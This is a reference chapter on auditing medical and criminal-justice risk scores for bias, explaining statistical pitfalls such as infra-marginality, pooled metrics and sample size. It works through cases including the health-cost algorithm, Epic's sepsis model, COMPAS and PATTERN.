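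### Average outcomes and hidden thresholds

People tested human decisions for bias long before they tested software, and one of the most popular methods, the outcome test, has a flaw that also affects software audits. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of White drivers, the police seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

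*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can go wrong. Suppose White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers are the riskier ones. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches of White drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate for Black drivers indicates discrimination against them, even though officers applied the same rule to everyone.

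The test fails because discrimination concerns the threshold, the amount of suspicion just enough for a search, while the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

The error can even reverse the conclusion about which group is disadvantaged. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. These figures are consistent with police searching red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, which disadvantages the red group. They are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, which disadvantage the blue group. In the second case, the blue drivers' risks are more spread out,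 so officers can more easily tell who is carrying contraband.

Simoiu and colleagues responded with a "threshold test" that estimates the thresholds and the distribution of risk together, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. They found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in real data too. Because two different sets of thresholds can produce identical figures, their method has to assume a particular shape for the distribution of risk and some regularity across departments.

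The PPV of a risk score is a success rate, so it has the same weakness. But software gives the auditor one advantage, because its threshold is written down. In the imaginary hospital, the auditor can look only at patients who scored about 25%, just enough to be flagged. About 25% of those patients in group A will fall ill, and about 30% in group B, so group B patients have to be at higher risk to get the same care. The advantage disappears once a judge or nurse can overrule the score, because nobody has written down the threshold that person uses.

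### Overall figures that hide or distort the groups

Vendors often report a single figure for all patients. Some of these figures are weighted averages of the groups' figures. If the false negative rate is 30% for group A and 45% for group B, and group B contributes a tenth of the true cases, the overall rate is 31.5%. Anyone who knows each group's rate and share of the true cases can calculate this average, but the average alone obscures group B's higher rate.

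A tool's overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random ill patient above a random well one, can be lower than its AUC within every group. For example, if group A has an ill patient who scores 40% and a well one who scores 30%, and group B has an ill patient who scores 20% and a well one who scores 10%, the ranking is perfect within each group and both AUCs are 1.0. But when the groups are combined, the tool ranks only three of the four possible pairs of ill and well patients correctly, because the ill patient in group B scores below the well patient in group A. The overall AUC is therefore 0.75.

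*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) gives the general reason that subgroup AUCs don't determine the overall AUC. The AUC is calculated from pairs of one positive and one negative case, and subgroup AUCs leave out the many pairs whose members come from different groups. The overall AUC can also be higher than the subgroup AUCs. A tool that used only group membership would have an AUC of 0.5 within each group, but more than 0.5 overall if one group was sicker.

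Subtracting five points from everyone in group B leaves their order unchanged, so the imaginary hospital's software has the same AUC in both groups, and an auditor who compared only AUCs would pass it despite its latent bias.

Net benefit measures whether using a score does more good than harm. It counts the people whom the tool correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each needless treatment. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* compares giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to everyone with giving them only to people whose SCORE2 risk is above 3%. For men and women together, using SCORE2 had the higher net benefit, by the equivalent of about nine correctly treated people per 10,000. When the sexes were analyzed separately, using SCORE2 was better for women by about 34 per 10,000, but treating everyone was slightly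 better for men, by 16.

The pooled figure also assumes that correctly chosen men and women benefit equally from treatment. In the trials the paper cites, the drugs cut the rate of major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87. The overall verdict would reverse at a ratio above 2.16, so it holds here, though not by much. The paper uses the 3% threshold because it produced opposite results for men and women, so the example can't show how common such reversals are. The paper suggests that poor calibration in men may have caused this one.

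### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases in one group and 80% in another, and an auditor wants to detect the difference. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real gap of this size (power). The normal distribution turns these choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of true cases needed in each group is about

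(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

To compare how often a diagnostic tool catches a disease in two groups, an auditor can use only patients who have the disease, because the tool can't miss a case in a healthy person. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes 196 cases per group. If 5% of patients have the disease, the auditor needs 3,920 patients from the smaller group to find 196 cases. If that group makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital needs records on 39,200. If the auditor uses every case from the larger group instead of just 196, and the smaller group is the one with the 80% rate, the smaller group needs only about 133 cases, or roughly 27,000 patients in all. Smaller gaps require far more cases, and telling 90% from 85% takes about 680 per group.

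Many audits have little data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports one comparison of the share of readmissions a diabetes model caught in two racial groups, with 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. The paper also reran its audits using different numerical settings for the models' arithmetic, which should make no difference. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that were already uncertain because of sampling error changed, but none of the 43 clearer verdicts did.

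An audit of a small group usually finds "no significant difference", which readers easily take to mean that there is no bias. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the printed output of a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to show anything. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120.

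When a group is too small, even the most extreme result can't be statistically significant. Suppose a tool rejects 40% of all applicants and all three members of a small group. A fair tool would reject all three 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes.

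Small samples can also make an unbiased system look biased. One common summary of calibration averages the distance between predicted and observed risk, and since distances are never negative, random errors add up instead of cancelling. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) describes a dataset of 248 people in which the average error was 5.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown 4.3 points in a sample that size. A model can therefore look worse calibrated for a minority group than for the majority only because the minority group is smaller.

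Testing more groups produces more false alarms. Roy and colleagues checked 16 simulated diseases against 15 patient characteristics, for a total of 240 comparisons. At the standard 5% significance threshold, about 12 would look significant even if the models were perfectly fair, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. This correction makes real gaps harder to confirm, so the auditor needs even more patients.

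### Missing ethnicity and overlapping groups

An audit can't compare groups if nobody recorded which group people belong to. *MOTOR* (2023), which describes a model trained on medical records, used two datasets but could check only one for fairness, because the other contained no ethnicity data. On the dataset with ethnicity data, it compared the model with an older method. The uncertainty range for the difference between the two was more than 20 times as wide for American Indian and Alaska Native patients as for White patients.

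When some demographic data is missing, auditors may be unable to identify the people a model fails most often. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) found no gap above its limits among 62,285 records. The racial category with the highest false negative rate, at 40.5%, was "Other/Unknown", which had 4,119 records. The difference from the other categories was small, but if it had been large, auditors could not have identified which racial groups the model was failing.

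Auditors who lack ethnicity data can estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose the real false negative rates are 30% in group A and 45% in group B. If 5% of the people assigned to group A and 20% of those assigned to group B are in the wrong group, the auditor will measure about 31% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 11, and confirming it takes nearly twice as many cases. This assumes that the wrong guesses are random. People whose surname or address is unusual for their group may also get different treatment from the rest of the group, and then the measured gap could be too large or too small.

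Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a bias. For example, a tool might miss 20% of cases among women in ethnic group A and men in ethnic group B, but 40% among men in group A and women in group B. If the four sets are equally large, the tool misses 30% of cases in each sex and each ethnic group. An auditor can detect the difference only by looking at sex and ethnicity together, which quickly increases the number of patients needed. For the one-tenth group above, splitting by sex raises that number from 39,200 to 78,400, and splitting again into three age bands raises it to about 235,000.

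Few hospitals could supply that many records for one tool. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating groups that are too small to test as unresolved, and collecting more data or pooling similar groups where possible. If someone suspects harm in a group that is still too small, it recommends using other evidence: how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how group membership could affect the result, and what the organisation's documents show about its practice.

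## Outcome audits of medical tools in use

An outcome audit compares a deployed system's outputs, group by group, with what later happened to the people it scored. Auditors who did this for medical tools found several kinds of fault, usually years after hospitals started relying on the tools.

### The health-cost algorithm

Many US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Nurses coordinate each patient's treatment, and the patient gets extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the US each year.

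*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how one of the most widely used products worked at a large academic hospital. Each year the software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, using age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

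The researchers obtained the software's need scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, the Black patients were considerably sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for the White patients.

A count of conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it would understate how ill Black patients were if they saw doctors less often. Test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. They had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. Their HbA1c, the diabetes marker, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers say implies a 30% difference in the death rate.

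The software looked fair, however, when the researchers compared its scores with costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The developer had trained the software to predict total medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Anyone who audited it against costs would have passed it. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries had evaluated this product and nine others by how accurately they predicted costs.

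Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They can't tell from their own data how much each contributed.

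### How an accurate prediction becomes a biased score

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients are equally ill. Group A's care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Group B's care costs $1,500 because its patients find it harder to get appointments.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly bill, group A | Yearly bill, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
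| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 1 | 60 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Suppose the software predicts every bill exactly and the programme has 20 places. Patients in group A have the 20 largest bills, so group B gets no places, even though ten of its members have five conditions each. If the hospital ranked patients by number of conditions instead, each group would get ten places.

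The table also shows the researchers' finding that patients with equal scores were not equally sick across groups. A predicted bill of $6,000 means three conditions in group A and four in group B. The predictions are already perfect, so more data or a better model wouldn't help, and the developer would have to change the label.

### What changing the label achieved

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that did not retrain the software, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The researchers replaced White patients just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White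 patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which a real tool would have to predict. So the 46.5% shows how large the bias was, and a hospital that changed the label should expect a smaller improvement.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients excluded from training. "Avoidable costs" here means the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

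| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that hopes the programme will save money. A health system could reasonably defend any of the three labels, but the choice greatly changes which patients the model selects.

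Doctors had a chance to correct for the software's bias, since the hospital asked for their opinion on everyone who scored above the 55th percentile, but they corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the hospital had picked those with the most predicted conditions from the same score bands. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so doctors weren't responsible for the whole result. And a doctor with a patient's score and chart had no easy way to see that White patients were healthier than Black patients with the same score.

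Unlike the doctors, the researchers had thousands of patients' scores, the cost of those patients' care, and a measure of their health that didn't come from their bills. Most of this information was in the hospital's own records, but someone had to combine it.

The manufacturer also had the data needed for this analysis. After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out in October 2019, they were still working on a version for hospitals. The hospital in the study had scores from 2013, so the software was in use there at least six years before the paper reported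 its bias.

Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in KFF's June 2026 podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* The history of a different product, Epic's sepsis model, suggests that hospitals can be slow to act even on a prominent audit.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. They reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) that its AUC was 0.63, when guessing would give 0.5. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with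 sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

This fault affected patients in general, so it was not a latent bias as this reference uses the term, but it was hard to notice for similar reasons. Most patients never develop sepsis, so staff expect many false alarms. When the model misses a case, a doctor who diagnoses it anyway may never think about the model.

A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, suggests that the alerts added little. It covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, or 41%. But when the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window, it detected 14.7% of cases. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis, possibly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor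 who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor knew.

Epic's own tests had given much better results, partly because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise a definition to be useful to hospitals or patients. As with the health-cost algorithm, the developer had tested the model against its own label, and outsiders found the problem by using a different one.

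The audit was slow. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the study period as December 2018 to October 2019, but the results came out in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. Epic released a second version in 2022. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

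*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set each model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version performed better, but a hospital can't assume it will get the best of these results. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

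Even the improved AUC depends on what the auditor counts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an auditor can judge the model once per hospital stay or once per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the new version both ways and found an AUC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-score result is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives the alerts.

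Wong and colleagues also looked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major differences beyond that. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some kinds of bias. They measured performance by AUC, which can't detect a uniform shift in one group's scores. They also reported typical scores for each group, which might reveal a large shift, but they didn't report how many cases the model missed in each group.

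Their definition of sepsis could also hide a bias. It counted only patients for whom staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. If doctors and the model both overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they both miss will look like correct negatives.

### Pulse oximeters

A biased instrument can mislead doctors and feed bad data to every model that uses its readings. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate blood oxygen, tend to overstate it in patients with darker skin. They have been common in hospitals since the 1980s. Researchers reported as early as 1990 that they were less accurate in Black patients, but most hospitals kept using them as before.

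The problem became widely known in December 2020, when doctors at the University of Michigan published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the blood test showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

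Intensive-care staff had seen oxygen readings from both the pulse oximeter clip and the blood test for decades. The two often disagree slightly in patients of any colour, so a single mismatch looks like ordinary measurement error. The doctors found the pattern by sorting thousands of mismatches by race, which was possible only because the blood test measures oxygen in a different way. An audit that used the clip's readings as both the model's input and the true oxygen level would have missed the pattern.

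### Robot Laura

Robot Laura, a Brazilian tool, uses vital signs, including oxygen saturation, to warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse. By 2021, it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics over five years. The Inter-American Development Bank then commissioned an audit from Eticas, an organisation that evaluates algorithms. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the results.

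The auditors used 2,874 records, supplied by the developer, from one hospital in southern Brazil. The model predicted whether patients would die in hospital, and the developer had set it to over-predict deaths so that it would miss few of them. It predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, while 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women died. On these averages, the model seems to over-predict deaths even more for women than for men.

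The results changed when Eticas split the patients by age as well as sex. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the model flagged, its prediction was right for 67.9% of men but only 39.3% of women. The model also missed disproportionately many cases among younger women, with disparity ratios of 1.43 for those aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 for those aged 40 to 59. Eticas accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. The auditors recommended that the developer recalibrate the tool and that hospitals warn staff that it underestimates the risk for women under 40.

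Eticas's results justify a warning, but the size of the gap in error rates is uncertain. If about half of the records belonged to women, roughly 177 women died. Probably only a small share of them were under 40, too few for a precise comparison. A lower death rate among young women could also explain some of the gap without any fault in the model. Eticas also found that the model was poorly calibrated in the middle range of scores, where men and women differed most, which is better evidence of a fault.

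Galdon Clavell and Magaard's list of data fields includes sex and age but not ethnicity, so the audit could not test whether misleading oximeter readings caused the model to underrate patients with darker skin.

A funder paid for this audit and the developer handed over the records, so it did not depend on a nurse or patient noticing a problem. Such arrangements are rare. Over ten years, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent evaluations of systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia.

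### The UK liver score

Since 2018, the UK's transplant service has used a Transplant Benefit Score to help decide which adult on the waiting list to offer a donated liver. The score estimates how much of the next five years each patient would survive with and without the transplant. Patients with a larger difference between the two estimates get priority.

Patients and doctors became concerned that younger people were waiting too long, and the *Financial Times* reported on the problem in 2023, five years after the score came into use. The score's five-year limit can cause such delays. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 60-year-old would live for 2 years without and 4.3 with. The calculated gain is 1.1 years for the 30-year-old and 2.3 for the 60-year-old, so the liver goes to the older patient. The younger patient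 might have gained 30 years, but the score doesn't count any time after year five.

Every prediction in this example could be correct, in which case an auditor who compared predicted with actual five-year survival would find no fault. An auditor who compared the health-cost algorithm's predictions with actual costs would also find none.

### When the objective is the problem

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits often start too late. Once an institution has decided what a system should predict, an audit "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk "bias laundering", but don't suggest that auditors hide discrimination on purpose. They want audits to establish who chose the objective, what the alternatives were, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026)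 describes an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with a similar message: hospitals have to examine their training data and how they use a tool.

The actuaries' evaluation of the health-cost algorithm is a good example of this concern. Another comes from outside medicine, in Eticas's audit of a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The ministry described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model actually predicted whether the child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that this target was chosen over others because the model could predict it best. Many severely mistreated children never enter the programme, so the model could miss them and still achieve its excellent AUC of 0.94. At the threshold that triggered alerts, it identified only 73% of the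 children who did enter the programme.

But Obermeyer and colleagues, and Eticas with the child-welfare model, uncovered these flawed objectives by auditing software that was already in use. They found the flaws because they didn't accept the developer's label as the truth. An auditor can usually measure need in several ways and compare a score with all of them. Obermeyer and colleagues used chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and at equal scores Black patients were worse off on each. A developer could dispute any one of these measures but would find it difficult to explain away all of them.

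Using several measures helps only if they don't share a flaw. Costs, diagnoses and hospital visits all depend on whether a patient can get to a doctor. In a comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus recommend setting out how the data arose, including unrecorded influences. If a model of health need has no data on access to care, its developers should work out how access affects costs and differs between ethnic groups. An auditor who did that for the health-cost algorithm would have good reason to look for a blood test as a measure of health.

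Whether an audit is published also matters. Eticas delivered its child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the model is still scoring children.

The dispute over the liver score is ethical, so extra measurements would not resolve it. Doctors could estimate survival over 20 years instead of five. The estimates would be less precise, and younger patients would move up the list. Whether to make that change depends on whether a donated liver should go to the person who would otherwise die soonest or to the person who would gain the most years. An auditor can calculate who gains and who loses under each rule, but Ragnedda and Ruiu are right that somebody should have to defend the choice of rule in public.

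## Outcome audits of recidivism scores

Auditors of recidivism scores usually have only one outcome to compare them with, a new arrest, whereas auditors of the health-cost algorithm could use blood tests as well as bills. Even arrest data can be hard to obtain. Journalists used public records to audit COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts consult. The US Justice Department reviews PATTERN, the federal prison score, because a law requires it to. Eticas audited RisCanvi, a prison score used in Catalonia, without access to the government's own data.

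### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, ran their own study. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanours, took a child's bike and scooter, and COMPAS rated her risk 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old White man who had served five years for armed robbery, shoplifted some tools and was rated 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

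The opening comparison of two people can't show that a score is biased. In ProPublica's own statistical model, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, so Borden's age may explain much of the difference between the two scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters assembled the data for their audit. They chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. These files didn't show what the defendants did next, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

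They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because the maker's own guide gave two years as the period COMPAS predicts. Traffic tickets and missed court dates didn't count. A score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", counted as a flag. The results for Black and White defendants, with the first two rows calculated from ProPublica's counts, were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
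|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged as higher risk. ProPublica cites a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army that found a similar gap among 532 men in a work-release programme. A different risk tool had wrongly classed 43% of the Black men and 28% of the White men as high risk. Whiteacre urged institutions to check their own scores with a simple table comparing predictions with outcomes by race.

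### The maker's reply and the errors in the data

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis. It mainly argued that a given score meant a similar chance of reoffending in both groups, and the bottom row of the table supports this. In every risk category, Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than White defendants. By Northpointe's test, if anything, COMPAS understated Black defendants' risk of arrest.

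Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* sides with the company and says ProPublica's findings have a "substantial statistical flaw". That seems too harsh, because the gap in false positives is real. But it is a mistake to infer from this gap that the formula is biased, because an imperfect score can't equalise every measure when the groups' arrest rates differ.

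By the table's figures, the difference in reoffending rates accounts for roughly 15 of the 21 points in the gap. If White defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, while COMPAS still missed the same share of White reoffenders and its flags for White defendants were still correct as often, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been 38% instead of 23%. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, but a well-calibrated score tends to do that in any group with more high-risk people.

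ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same sex and age band with similar records and the same later behaviour. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public data. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. One likely reason is that ProPublica's model sorted people into three broad age bands, so it treated a defendant of 26 like one of 44. If COMPAS scores those two differently and Black defendants are younger on average, an effect of age would appear in the model as an effect of race.

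ProPublica also made a mistake in building its two-year dataset. It stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept many who had. The dataset therefore contains too many reoffenders, which inflates the arrest rates in the table and the shares of flagged people with a new arrest. The main comparison still holds, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend and the false negative rate only from those who did.

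The same records show a clearer fault in how COMPAS rated women. Among people rated high risk, 61% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. The same label meant a much lower risk for women, so COMPAS failed the test that Northpointe preferred. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

The two sides of the dispute over race focused on different people. One was concerned with judges, who use the score to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and it predicted this about equally well for both groups. The other was concerned with defendants who would not reoffend, whose chance of being flagged anyway depended heavily on race. Further analysis of the Broward records could not settle which concern should count for more.

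### Is a new arrest a fair yardstick?

Both sides also treated a new arrest as proof of a new crime and the absence of one as proof of good behaviour, which risks the label bias described earlier. Brookings gives the example of marijuana, which Black and White Americans use at roughly equal rates, although courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who studied another risk tool. They found racial gaps more consistently in the US than in Canada and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measure of "true" recidivism. Atkinson and Casagrande argue that higher crime rates are not enough to explain the racial disparities in US criminal justice.

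If both groups had reoffended equally often, police in Broward County would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 31% more often than White ones to produce the whole gap in recorded reoffending, for example 78% of them against 60%. That is easy to believe for drug possession or driving with an expired licence, because police find these offences mostly where they look for them.

Heavier policing is a less plausible explanation for racial gaps in arrests for violent crime, because a victim usually calls the police. Brookings notes that convictions for violent crime seem to match what is known about victimisation, and recommends them as a less biased outcome. In ProPublica's tables, about 14% of Black and 9% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.3 for all crimes. The ratio should have been lower for violent crimes if heavier policing of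 minor offences explained the whole gap.

So policing of minor offences probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it may explain much of it. This evidence is limited, because police may solve more violent crimes in some neighbourhoods than in others. The figures also don't show why people offend.

An auditor who switches to violent crime or to convictions gets a better outcome measure but far fewer cases. ProPublica counted 736 violent reoffenders, compared with 3,251 reoffenders of any kind. Convictions also reflect any bias prosecutors and juries have.

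### PATTERN: a review required by law

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk score for federal prisoners, review it every year and publish the results. The score affects how soon people go home. Prisoners with eligible offences earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those who stay in the two lowest risk categories earn an extra 5 days, which adds up to about two months over a year of participation.

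The fourth review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. They counted any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as recidivism, apart from most traffic offences. The tool, PATTERN, ranked people fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776, higher than that of COMPAS in ProPublica's data.

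PATTERN's general reoffending score overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, both men and women, relative to White prisoners. People with the same score therefore did not reoffend equally often. In Broward County, people with the same COMPAS score had reoffended at roughly equal rates, with a small gap in the opposite direction, so a finding about one recidivism score can't be assumed to hold for another. If police arrest Black people more readily, arrest figures overstate their reoffending, and PATTERN's true overprediction for them is larger than measured.

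PATTERN accounts for sex differences better than Broward County did. It has separate formulas for men and women, which are necessary because 47% of the men and 31% of the women reoffended within three years. The formulas for general recidivism placed 81% of women and 52% of men in the two lowest risk categories at their last assessment.

The reviews have led to changes. The first, in January 2021, found discrepancies in how the department had scored and coded the risk factors, and the department rebuilt the tool. The new version came into use in 2022, but according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, the department admitted that this version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues". The Attorney General also moved the cutoffs between risk categories, which reduced the tool's racial impact. The new cutoffs change how many people lose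 credit because of the overprediction, but Black and White prisoners with the same score still differ in risk.

The department is also looking for a better measure of recidivism than rearrest. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced that it would work with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead. Nearly a year later, the National Institute of Justice couldn't say when the data would be ready.

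These reviews are slow, partly because they follow people for three years. The 2024 report describes people who had left prison about five years earlier. Hester and Labrecque had to calculate their scores from old prison files because the current version did not exist when they were released. The review therefore tests the formula but would miss mistakes that staff make when scoring prisoners. Resch (2026), in *Six Years of the First Step Act*, reports that more recent federal figures, for 2024, still show disparities under the Act. These disparities could come from the score or from other rules, such as the list of offences that disqualify a prisoner from earning credits.

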